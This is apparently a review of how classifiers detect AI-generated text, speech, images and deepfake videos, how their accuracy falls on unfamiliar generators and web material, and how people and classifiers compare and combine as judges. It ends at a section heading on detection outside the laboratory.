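Developers usually report how well a classifier does on items held out from the collection it was trained on. An out-of-domain test uses content from generators or recording conditions absent from the training data, which is closer to real use. Several of the classifiers described below are nearly perfect on the first kind of test and close to guessing on the second. Rewriting, compression and noise also tend to lower scores.

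### How text classifiers work

One kind of text classifier measures how predictable the wording is. Chatbots write by choosing probable next words, so another language model tends to find their text less surprising than human writing. The simplest version computes the average log-probability of the words:

L = (1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the scoring model gives each word based on the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/4, L is −1.39, and if every word has a probability of 1/20, L is −3.00. A higher L suggests AI writing.

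Subject and genre also affect predictability. A standard legal clause is predictable even if a person wrote it, so newer methods judge predictability by comparison. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's probability with the probabilities the scoring model assigns to other wordings, and Binoculars compares the scores of two related language models.

The other kind of classifier learns directly from examples of human and AI writing. The commercial tools GPTZero and Pangram work this way, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts, so the network cannot tell them apart by subject alone.

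*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) puts 61 published classifiers into one toolkit, 36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for speech, and reruns the original experiments. The table shows the AUC of four text classifiers when ChatGPT either wrote a news summary from scratch or worked on a human-written one.

| Classifier | Write | Expand | Polish | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
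| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| ImBD (trained on examples) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ReMoDetect (scores how well the text fits people's preferences) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Detecting machine text by its predictability works well when the machine wrote everything but fails when the machine started from a person's text. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC of 0.27 means it usually scored the human original higher than the machine's rewrite.

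Classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar subjects. RADAR, a trained classifier, separated Claude 3's news summaries from human ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), but it was close to guessing on Claude 3's medical texts (0.52).

Some published scores also could not be reproduced. GECScore, which measures how much a grammar corrector changes a text, had an AUC of 0.89 in its original paper but 0.45 in DetectZoo, which used the configuration described in that paper. Other scores depend heavily on the metric. On RAID, a large public collection of mostly AI-written text, one classifier had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, but an average precision of 0.95. Average precision rises with the share of AI-written text in the test, so almost any classifier scores very high on a collection like this.

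### What happens when a new language model appears

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar generators comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). The study used 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each of 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, condensed every abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them.

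The researchers trained classifiers on different selections of these rewrites. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of human-written abstracts, then measured the hit rate on papers left out of training.

A classifier trained on text from the same model it was tested on detected a median of 99.9% of rewrites. Training only on a company's earlier models is more realistic, because text from a new model appears before anyone has collected examples of it. In 18 of 20 such tests the detection rate stayed above 85%, but it fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

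Age alone doesn't make a classifier fail. One trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI model since GPT-5. Classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI models also failed on GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites.

Vocabulary explains much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of each pair of models, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

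JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D(P‖M) is the sum, over all words, of P(word) × log₂[P(word)/M(word)]. It is 0 if two models use every word equally often and 1 if they share no words. Across 253 pairs of models, the larger the divergence, the less well a classifier trained on one model detected text from the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their companies' earlier models. Anyone running a classifier could compute this figure from a sample of a new model's writing, before the classifier starts to fail.

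#### Covering every model at once

Collecting examples from all 23 models does not fully solve the problem. The table compares two ways of using those examples with Pangram, which Nakajima and Mizuno tested as a customer would use it.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 classifiers, flagging if any one fires | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One classifier trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |
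| Pangram (version 3.3.2) | 0.02% | 79.8% |

With a 1% false alarm rate each, the 23 classifiers would together flag 21% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³) if their errors were independent. They flagged 11.9% because they often wrongly flagged the same abstracts.

If 200 of 1,000 submitted abstracts were Muse-Glimmer rewrites, the 23 classifiers would flag 197 of them but also about 95 human-written abstracts, so about a third of their flags would be wrong. The single classifier would flag 132 rewrites and about 6 human-written abstracts. Pangram would flag about 40 rewrites and probably no human-written abstracts.

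Setting the 23 thresholds jointly is a better compromise. It cut false alarms to about the single classifier's level and missed only one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

### False alarms from commercial text classifiers

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists vendors' claims of 99.98% accuracy for Pangram on AI-generated text, and 99.76% accuracy for GPTZero with a false alarm rate of 0.08%.

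Independent tests mostly support the low false alarm rates. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, and neither flagged any. That result is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 1.8%. RAID is public, so the vendors may have trained on it.

Both tools also return a "mixed" label, and the false alarm rate depends on whether the user counts it as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the tools on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any AI label was presumably wrong. Both tools rarely labeled these essays plain "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence labels as well made its false alarms about ten times as common.

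Hit rates vary much more than the advertising suggests. Pangram and GPTZero caught every AI text in the *Synthetic Sources?* test, which used recent models. But in Nakajima and Mizuno's test of rewritten abstracts, Pangram missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer), even though they counted an "AI-assisted" label as a success. It also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The task may explain part of the difference between the studies, since an abstract rebuilt from a human author's key points contains more human material than a text written from scratch. Pangram's developers retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

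The two leading tools, GPTZero and Pangram, also disagree on some articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the AI ones. The test cannot show whether GPTZero missed many AI articles or Pangram wrongly flagged many human ones, because it is not known who wrote the articles.

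*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven classifiers, with Pangram first at 0.98 and GPTZero second at 0.91. Originality.ai, another commercial tool, scored 0.90. It caught more AI text but also flagged more human text, which may reflect a lower threshold as much as weaker ability.

These averages can hide unfairness to particular writers. Nakajima and Mizuno cite evidence that classifiers flag non-native English writers more often, and a test on edited *PNAS* abstracts would not reveal this difference.

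### How speech classifiers work

A speech classifier starts from the waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. RawNet2, a common baseline, takes four seconds of sound, or 64,000 measurements, and passes them through 20 filters that each respond to a band of frequencies. Further layers combine the results over time into one score. AASIST, another baseline, analyzes relations between moments in time and frequency bands, such as a pitch that moves too smoothly while the breath noise stays constant.

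Newer systems start with a large network that has learned the general structure of speech from huge collections of unlabelled recordings. Developers then need far fewer labelled fakes to train the part that classifies speech as real or synthetic.

Researchers compare speech classifiers by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a classifier wrongly rejects genuine clips as often as it wrongly accepts fakes. An equal error rate of 10% means 90% accuracy at that threshold, and guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

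#### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for detecting synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, which is harder than earlier editions. Its recordings come from more than 4,000 volunteers using their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers in a sound-treated room. The people who built the fakes could also test them against stand-in classifiers and improve them. The test contained 16 kinds of fake, none of which appeared in the training data.

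| Classifier | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, baseline | 36.0% |
| AASIST, baseline | 29.1% |
| Best entry using only the supplied data | 8.6% |
| Best entry using outside data and pretrained networks | 2.6% |

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured error rates of 5.2% for RawNet2 and 1.0% for AASIST on ASVspoof 2019. Both baselines still failed after the organisers trained them on the new data, so their designs did not cope with more varied recordings and unseen fakes. Most of the best entries in the open category used pretrained networks.

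Later research has not removed the weak spots. In 2026, *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reported a 3.6% error rate on the same test and 0.03% on another collection, SpoofCeleb. On the first test, error rates ranged from 0.5% for the easiest kind of fake to 7.7% for the hardest. Ready-made voice-cloning systems produced both of these kinds, so the general type of generator does not predict how hard a fake is to detect.

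The competition also exposed poor calibration, which would matter as soon as anyone used these systems. The organisers scored each entry with a cost:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine clips rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. The winning open entry had a detection cost of 0.075 at the best possible threshold. But the standard threshold for calibrated scores is −ln 1.9, or −0.64, and this system's scores all fell between 0 and 1, so every clip passed as genuine and the detection cost was 1. The third-placed entry separated real from fake slightly less well but had a detection cost of 0.14 at the standard threshold, so it would have been far more useful without adjustment.

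#### Other collections

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested four systems with pretrained networks on about 1,000 clips sampled from each of three collections. The collections included FoR, an older set of real and synthetic speech, and In-the-Wild, which consists of celebrity recordings and fakes from the internet.

| Speech classifier | ASVspoof 2019 | FoR | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R + SLS | 0.4% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
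| AntiDeepfake, Wav2Vec2 | 0.2% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| AntiDeepfake, HuBERT | 0.0% | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| AntiDeepfake, XLS-R 2B | 0.6% | 8.8% | 1.2% |

XLS-R + SLS gives the clearest comparison because ASVspoof 2019 is familiar to it and the other two collections are not. Its error rate rose about thirtyfold on the unfamiliar collections. The three AntiDeepfake systems had extra training on 74,000 hours of varied speech, which probably explains why they did better on celebrity recordings. That training helped less on FoR. The paper describes ASVspoof 2019 as familiar to the AntiDeepfake systems in one place and unseen in another, so their results on it are harder to interpret.

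### How image and video classifiers work

A video classifier usually finds the face in each frame, crops it and looks for several kinds of trace:

- **Single frames.** Generators build an image by enlarging a small internal version of it, which can leave regular relations between neighbouring pixels. Unnatural texture is another clue.
- **Motion.** Small details may change between frames in ways that a real face would not.
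- **Joins.** A swapped face has to blend into the original head, and the two sides of the border may differ in sharpness, colour or noise.

Fully generated video has no join, so a classifier trained mainly on face swaps may have little to go on.

Image classifiers use the single-frame traces and other methods. One method passes a picture through part of an image generator and back. If the picture returns almost unchanged, it probably came from a similar generator. AEROBLADE, which uses this method, was 97% accurate on images from one version of Stable Diffusion but near chance on several collections made with GANs, an older family of generators.

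The scores of three more image classifiers from DetectZoo fall quickly as the test images become less like the training data. The developers trained all three on GAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses.

| Image classifier | ForenSynths (mostly GANs) | GenImage (mostly diffusion models) | Chameleon (highly realistic images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FatFormer | 98.5% | 77.4% | 57.7% |
| NPR | 91.5% | 94.5% | 59.3% |
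| UniFD | 89.6% | 78.9% | 54.8% |

NPR, which measures the relations between neighbouring pixels, transferred well to diffusion models. But no classifier in the toolkit exceeded 64% on Chameleon, so a classifier that does well on one unfamiliar collection may still do poorly on another.

### Fakes collected from the web

DetectZoo has no video classifiers. The best evidence for video comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Most were suspicious items that people had submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, or flagged on social media. The material covers 52 languages and 88 websites.

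The tests covered nine openly available classifiers, seven companies' tools, and the same open classifiers after further training on 60% of the collection. The table gives the best AUC in each column.

| Channel | Open classifier, original test data | Same classifier, web collection | Best open classifier after further training | Best commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
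| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The other two video classifiers fell from 0.87 and 0.95 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. AASIST fell to 0.43. The abstract gives an average drop of 50% for video, but the paper's own figures give 41%. Either way, the classifiers lost most of their ability.

Further training greatly improved the open classifiers on sound and video, bringing them close to the commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues infer that companies' advantage comes mainly from better training data. However, the retrained classifiers had seen other items from the same collection, so their improved scores no longer measure out-of-domain performance and are weak evidence of how well they would detect fakes from 2026.

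Several features of the study affect the absolute figures. People submitted items because they were unsure about them, so both the real and fake ones were probably harder than average. The researchers also left out any file that a classifier could not process, which inflates the scores of classifiers that often fail to run. The audio scores are probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial classifiers agreed.

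Most of these video classifiers are built on the assumption that a fake affects the whole video and is confined to faces, and their errors reflect this. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake and 17% lower when the alteration was somewhere other than a face. Videos that appeared to come from diffusion models such as Sora lowered the accuracy of two classifiers by 21%. Further training that included such videos reduced the gap to 5%, but altered objects and places remained difficult to detect.

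### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier learns whatever feature separates the real items from the fake ones in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with how the fakes were made. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

Nakajima and Mizuno removed a punctuation difference from their texts before training. Their human abstracts had passed through publishing systems that left straight quotation marks and two hyphens for a dash, while the models' rewrites had curved marks and proper dashes. A classifier could have scored well from punctuation alone and then labeled as synthetic the writing of anyone whose word processor curves quotation marks. The researchers converted every text to the plain style, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. They sent Pangram the unconverted versions, and it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even with the punctuation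 differences intact.

A classifier can use silence as a shortcut to detect synthetic speech, because a generator may leave a different pause before the first word than a person at a microphone does. The ASVspoof 5 organisers trimmed the silence from both ends of the test clips so that classifiers could not use this difference.

Differences in recording quality are harder to remove. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) tested a classifier trained on other speech, which caught nearly every fake in ASVspoof 5 but often rejected the genuine clips. The paper attributes this to compression, which the organisers had applied only to the test set. Its next experiments point to a broader cause. Training on ASVspoof 5's own data halved the error rate, while adding examples of the hardest type of compression changed little. The classifier may have labelled genuine clips as fake because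 the speakers and microphones were unfamiliar.

An AUC well below 0.5 strongly suggests that a classifier learned a shortcut. Mai and colleagues trained speech classifiers on other collections, and these scored 0.25, so they must have relied on some difference between real and synthetic speech that was reversed in the new recordings. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the open classifiers in their study also learned correlations that existed only in academic datasets.

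After further training on the web images, UFD (the same method as UniFD) called all of them fake. Its F1 score, which does not count real images correctly accepted, was 0.77, the highest of any image classifier in the comparison. About 63% of the images were fake, so calling every image fake gives that score. Its AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, shows that it could barely distinguish real images from fake ones.

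### Sound and picture together

Fusion classifiers use more than one channel, usually sound and picture. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* that researchers long focused on altered pictures and often overlooked sound, leaving joint analysis relatively unexplored.

Classifiers that use both sound and picture have two main designs. In one, separate networks turn the sound and the picture into lists of numbers, and a final network computes a score from both lists. The other learns from genuine videos which speech sounds go with which mouth movements, and gives a high score to a clip in which they do not match.

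Researchers measure each channel's contribution by ablation, which means removing one channel and seeing how far the score falls. The bell-curve model gives an estimate of this drop. In this model, a picture classifier with an AUC of 0.79 and a sound classifier with an AUC of 0.93, like the best commercial tools in Deepfake-Eval-2024, have d′ values of 1.14 and 2.09. The table gives the hit rates calculated from these values, assuming that errors in the two channels are independent and that every method has a false alarm rate of about 10%.

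| What is fake | Picture classifier only | Sound classifier only | Weighted sum of both scores | Flag if either classifier fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture | 44% | 79% | 86% | 77% |
| Sound only | 10% | 79% | 70% | 69% |
| Picture only | 44% | 10% | 23% | 34% |

The weighted sum works best when both channels are fake. When only the picture is fake, the authentic soundtrack counts as evidence that the clip is real, and the hit rate falls to about half that of the picture classifier alone. Flagging a clip when either classifier's score exceeds its threshold catches some of these fakes. But each threshold must then be stricter to keep the total false alarm rate at 10%, so this rule does worse than the weighted sum when both channels are fake.

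The result of an ablation depends on which channels are faked in the benchmark. If every fake has a synthetic voice, the picture will seem to add almost nothing. A developer who drops the picture network on that evidence will have a classifier that cannot detect a face swap over authentic sound.

Checking whether speech matches lip movements should help most with these partly fake clips, where the mismatch is largest. But it can also cause false alarms on genuine recordings, such as films dubbed into another language. Even the trained analysts who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 sometimes confused dubbing with lip-synchronised fakes.

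Chandra and colleagues tested two openly available fusion classifiers of this kind. One learns from genuine video and looks for unusual combinations of sound and picture, and the other looks for small inconsistencies between the two. Both did about as poorly as the single-channel classifiers. The test should have favoured them, since the analysts who labelled the videos had used the match between mouth and voice as a main sign of authenticity. What the classifiers had learned from academic datasets about how sound and picture match did not carry over to videos from the web.

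#### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models are general-purpose systems that accept pictures or sound as well as text, so a user can upload a clip and ask whether it is real. They need no special training on labelled fakes, and they may have information that a specialised classifier lacks, such as what a politician looked like in a given year. They also give reasons, though these may not describe what led to the verdict.

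The answer usually comes as words instead of a score. Without a score, an operator cannot set a threshold that holds false alarms at 1%, the way Nakajima and Mizuno did with their text classifiers.

A classifier can make mostly one kind of error even on a simple visual question. While preparing their collection, Chandra and colleagues used GPT-4o to find images containing photorealistic faces. The images it selected usually did contain them, but it missed so many others that the researchers checked every rejected image by hand.

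## Experiments comparing and combining people and classifiers

Classifiers lose so much accuracy on unfamiliar material that the choice of test items can decide whether they beat people. Several studies have tested both on the same items. In some, the classifiers were nearly perfect and people did little better than guessing, while in others people were clearly ahead.

### Head-to-head tests

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 95 classifiers and 200 people. The study began after an American judge asked in early 2025 for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. Classifiers failed to detect the face-swapped versions, and the researchers suspected that the moving camera and the small, partly hidden face caused this.

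They therefore used two sets of 1,000 videos, each half fake. DF40 is a standard benchmark of YouTube clips, mostly of well-lit people facing the camera. For the second set, CharadesDF, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking from a mug, and the researchers swapped the faces with FaceFusion, a public tool that requires no coding. For each set, 100 people judged 60 randomly chosen videos.

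In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues tested 2,203 students on still faces and 1,901 on ten-second videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 competition. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues showed 110 people 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, a collection of celebrity videos with faked sound, faked picture or both.

| Test | People | Classifiers | Classifiers' familiarity with the material |
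|---|---|---|---|
| Postiglione and colleagues, DF40 | 74.3% | 61.0% (average of 95) | About a third had trained on DF40 |
| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | 78.4% | 53.7% (average of 95) | None |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, still faces | 49% | 97% and 79% | Chosen because they work on this type of generator |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 63% | 49% and 39% | None |
| Hashmi and colleagues, clips with sound | 65.6% | 87.5–97.5% | All five had trained on the same collection |

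A careful operator could do better than the average of the 95 classifiers by choosing a good one. On DF40 the classifiers' scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of them must have beaten the average person. On the home videos the standard deviation was only 4 points, and the average person scored almost six standard deviations above the average classifier, so probably no classifier in the study did as well.

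### Why the winner changes

Training data explains much of the pattern. Hashmi and colleagues tested classifiers trained on other clips from the same collection, made with the same tools. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately excluded video classifiers trained on the competition's videos. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the competition's winning model had an AUC of 0.95 on 54 of those videos, so the videos are not hard for every classifier.

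Familiarity can also produce high scores for the wrong reasons. LipForensics, one of the classifiers in the study by Hashmi and colleagues, examines mouth movements and ignores sound. It caught 19 of the 20 fakes, including at least three of the four that had authentic video and only a cloned voice. It may have learned a shortcut, such as a difference in how the collection's creators processed the files.

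Recording conditions matter too. The standard software that Postiglione and colleagues used to find and crop faces found none in 221 of the home videos, compared with 3 of the DF40 videos. Larger faces made the DF40 videos easier to classify, and helped people more than classifiers. People's accuracy rose from about 67% on the smallest faces to 87% on the largest. Colour balance affected the classifiers' accuracy on both sets of videos but not people's.

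The home videos may also have given people a clue that the classifiers could not use. Each volunteer's home appears in ten clips, five with the volunteer's own face and five with someone else's. A viewer shown 60 random clips would see, on average, about nine pairs of a genuine clip and a face swap from the same home. Anyone who remembered the room or the clothes could have noticed that the face had changed.

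Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that machines are better at judging still images and people are better at judging video. Their data fit this conclusion, but the classifiers' familiarity with the material also differed between images and video. Hashmi and colleagues' classifiers did very well on video, so video is not inherently too hard for machines. The conclusion about people is better supported, because motion gives them extra evidence and StyleGAN2's faces are known to look more real than photographs.

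### How the errors differ

| Test | Fakes caught by people | Real items flagged by people | Fakes caught by classifiers | Real items flagged by classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, still faces | 31% | 33% | 97% | 3% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 50% | 25% | 83% | 86% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, clips with sound | 57% | 25% | 95–100% | 0–20% |

For each test, the table shows the better of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' two classifiers. The rates for people in the last row are calculated from their accuracy and the share of their answers that were "fake" (41%). The participants had been told that half the clips were fake, so they were still too willing to answer "real".

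People missed half the fakes among Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' videos, while the classifier labelled almost every video fake. Raising its threshold would have reduced the false alarms but would not have made it useful, because it flagged real videos slightly more often than fakes.

Postiglione and colleagues found a similar contrast in confident errors, meaning scores that were wrong by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (fake). For each video, they averaged the scores of all the people who saw it and, separately, those of the classifiers. The groups of people made 27 confident errors across the two sets, 22 of them fakes accepted as real. The classifier group made 8, all of them real videos flagged as fake.

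In *Deepfake detection* (2020), two classifiers trained on other datasets performed poorly on deepfakes that people found very easy to spot.

No video in the study by Postiglione and colleagues caused a confident error in both groups, and the researchers conclude that when one group fails, the other typically succeeds. The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this, because confident errors were so rare that two unrelated groups would almost never share one. The results of combining the groups' scores are better evidence that their errors differ.

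### Averaging people and classifiers

Postiglione and colleagues first calculated a score for each group:

group score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p is a judge's score for the video, from 0 to 1, and w is that judge's accuracy on all the other videos they judged. Leaving out the video in question stops the right answer for that video from influencing the weights. The combined score gives the two groups equal influence:

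hybrid score = ½ (people's group score + classifiers' group score)

A score above 0.5 counts as "fake". Without the second step, the classifiers would have outweighed the people, because all 95 classifiers scored every video while only about six people saw each one (100 people × 60 videos ÷ 1,000 videos).

| Judges | DF40 | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One classifier | 61.0% | 53.7% |
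| Group of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Group of classifiers | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both groups | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The group figures for home videos seem to cover only the 779 in which the software found a face.

Combining six people's judgments raised accuracy by about 15 points. If six people of average accuracy made independent errors and settled ties by a coin toss, their majority would be right 89% of the time on DF40 and 93% on the home videos, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Majorities in the study by Josephs and colleagues were much less accurate than they would have been if errors were independent. One difference is that Postiglione and colleagues averaged ratings, so a confident judge counted for more than a hesitant one. People were more confident when they were right (0.87 on average for DF40) than when they were wrong (0.74), so their confidence added useful information.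 The classifiers' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong answers (0.85 and 0.81).

The cue combination formula from the experiments on presidential speeches gives an estimate of how much the classifiers could have contributed. On DF40, the group of people had an AUC of 0.952 and the classifiers had an AUC of 0.949, equivalent to d′ values of 2.35 and 2.31. If their errors were independent, the best combination would have an AUC of 0.990. The hybrid reached 0.988, so people and classifiers evidently relied on different evidence on this set.

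On the home videos, the classifiers' AUC was only 0.697, compared with 0.979 for people alone. Even the best weighting of people and classifiers would have raised the AUC only to about 0.982. The hybrid's AUC was 0.979, the same as for people alone, and its accuracy was 0.4 points lower than theirs, which could easily be chance.

Equal weighting did little harm there because the classifiers' wrong scores were mostly close to the middle. The classifier group misjudged 39% of the home videos but was confidently wrong on only 0.9%. A classifier group that was confidently wrong more often could have overruled the people.

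The hybrid made no confident errors on either set, which Postiglione and colleagues present as a major benefit. This is partly a result of averaging the scores. If people's score is wrong by 0.8 and the classifiers' score by 0.5, the average is wrong by 0.65, so the verdict is still wrong but no longer counts as a confident error. The hybrid misjudged 7.6% of the home videos.

### One person with a machine's verdict

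In practice, a person often sees a classifier's result and then decides alone. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, using two online studies with 15,016 participants. In the second, participants judged a video, saw the estimate of the competition's winning model and could then change their answer.

*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that accuracy rose from 66% to 73% and that the model's own accuracy was 65%. The 65% is surprisingly low for a model with an AUC of 0.95 on 54 of the competition's videos, so the two figures may refer to different sets of videos.

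People often ignored the model's advice. According to Josephs and colleagues' summary of the study, participants adjusted their answers 24% of the time and reversed them only 12% of the time. If 12% of answers were reversed and accuracy rose by 7 points, about 9 or 10 answers in every 100 went from wrong to right and 2 or 3 from right to wrong. When the model was wrong, seeing its estimate often lowered people's accuracy.

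Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, varied how accurate the advice was. More than 1,500 people judged 18 still faces alone and 18 with help, and marked the regions that led them to each decision. Unaided, they were right about 56% of the time. The researchers then gave groups of 50 people labels they said came from an AI, but which they had generated themselves to be right 90% or 10% of the time.

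| Advice | People's accuracy | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, accuracy not stated | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 90% accurate, accuracy stated | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| 90% accurate, described as 60% accurate | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 10% accurate, accuracy not stated | 56.6% | 47.6% |

Anyone who always followed the 90% accurate advice would have scored 90%. People who ignored it would still have agreed with it about 55% of the time, because both would often be right. The observed 62.8% therefore means the advice changed few answers. Telling people how accurate it was may have helped slightly, but a 2-point gain between groups of 50 could be chance.

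People largely disregarded the advice that was only 10% accurate, which protected them from being misled. But they did not notice that they could have scored 90% by doing the opposite. They received no feedback, so they could check the advice only against their own uncertain judgments.

Boyd and colleagues also showed people heat maps of the regions a real classifier had relied on. Accuracy stayed at about 56% with the maps, whether or not people also saw the classifier's decision.

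People reject good advice on other tasks too. In a lie detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a model reached an AUC of 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90.

#### Why independent verdicts can do better

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined why AI advice achieves so little, using ten existing datasets, including Groh and colleagues' deepfake judgments. They compared people who saw the AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-break procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

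The gap came from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its verdict 80% of the time against 47% for the second person. The AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements, so agreeing with it more often was better overall.

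Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by pairing answers that people had already given without advice, rather than running it live. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Making the fake look fake

Josephs and colleagues tried to make a machine's classification more convincing by changing the video. Their system predicts where a deepfake has faults that people would notice, then exaggerates the motion there so that the face ripples and warps.

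Study 1b tested separate groups of viewers under the five viewing conditions from the attention experiments, this time with every fake distorted. The hit rate rose from 73.3% to 95.1% in the baseline condition and stayed above 92% in the other four, so the distortion almost removed the effect of poor viewing conditions on hits.

But the researchers distorted only the fake clips. Viewers could succeed by learning that a rippling face meant "fake", and feedback after each clip confirmed this. A working system would first have to identify the fakes, and any real face it misclassified would ripple too.

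Study 2 compared the distortion with a written verdict such as "The model estimates that this video is FAKE". The 298 participants rated each video, saw one of the two kinds of advice, and could revise their rating. The distortion led to higher accuracy and confidence on medium and difficult fakes but made no difference on easy ones. People changed their ratings more often with the distortion, though not by larger amounts.

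The study used a simulated model that was always right. This isolates the effect of the display but cannot show how people would respond to mistaken advice. A warning that is harder to ignore could also be harder to reject when it is wrong.

People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to revise it after receiving advice (partial correlation −0.39). Once the researchers accounted for confidence, accuracy made no difference to whether people revised their answers.

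### Voice and text

Experiments on whether a classifier's advice helps people have mostly used faces and video. The closest voice study is the listening game by Müller and Choong, whose classifier averaged above 93% accuracy in both the 2021 and the 2026 versions. Players saw the classifier's answer only after giving their own, so the game compares people with a machine but does not test whether its advice helps them. Good advice might help listeners a great deal, but the classifiers that Mai and colleagues trained would have misled anyone who trusted them on unfamiliar recordings.

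*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of repeated exposure and feedback using videos with sound, leaves tests of classifier scores and explanations to future research.

For text, one of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues gives a hint. It concerns deceptive hotel reviews, not AI authorship, and unaided readers were right only 51.1% of the time. There, explained advice beat the procedure with a second person in three comparisons. If the verdicts are independent and both people have the same accuracy h, while the AI has accuracy a, that procedure is right with probability

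h² + 2h(1 − h)a

If an AI is right 90% of the time, adding people who are right 75% of the time would leave the combined accuracy at 90%. Adding people who are only guessing would lower it to 70%, because a coin toss would settle every disagreement. Many readers are close to guessing on short AI-written texts, so a second reader's vote could make the final verdict worse.

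## Detection outside the laboratory

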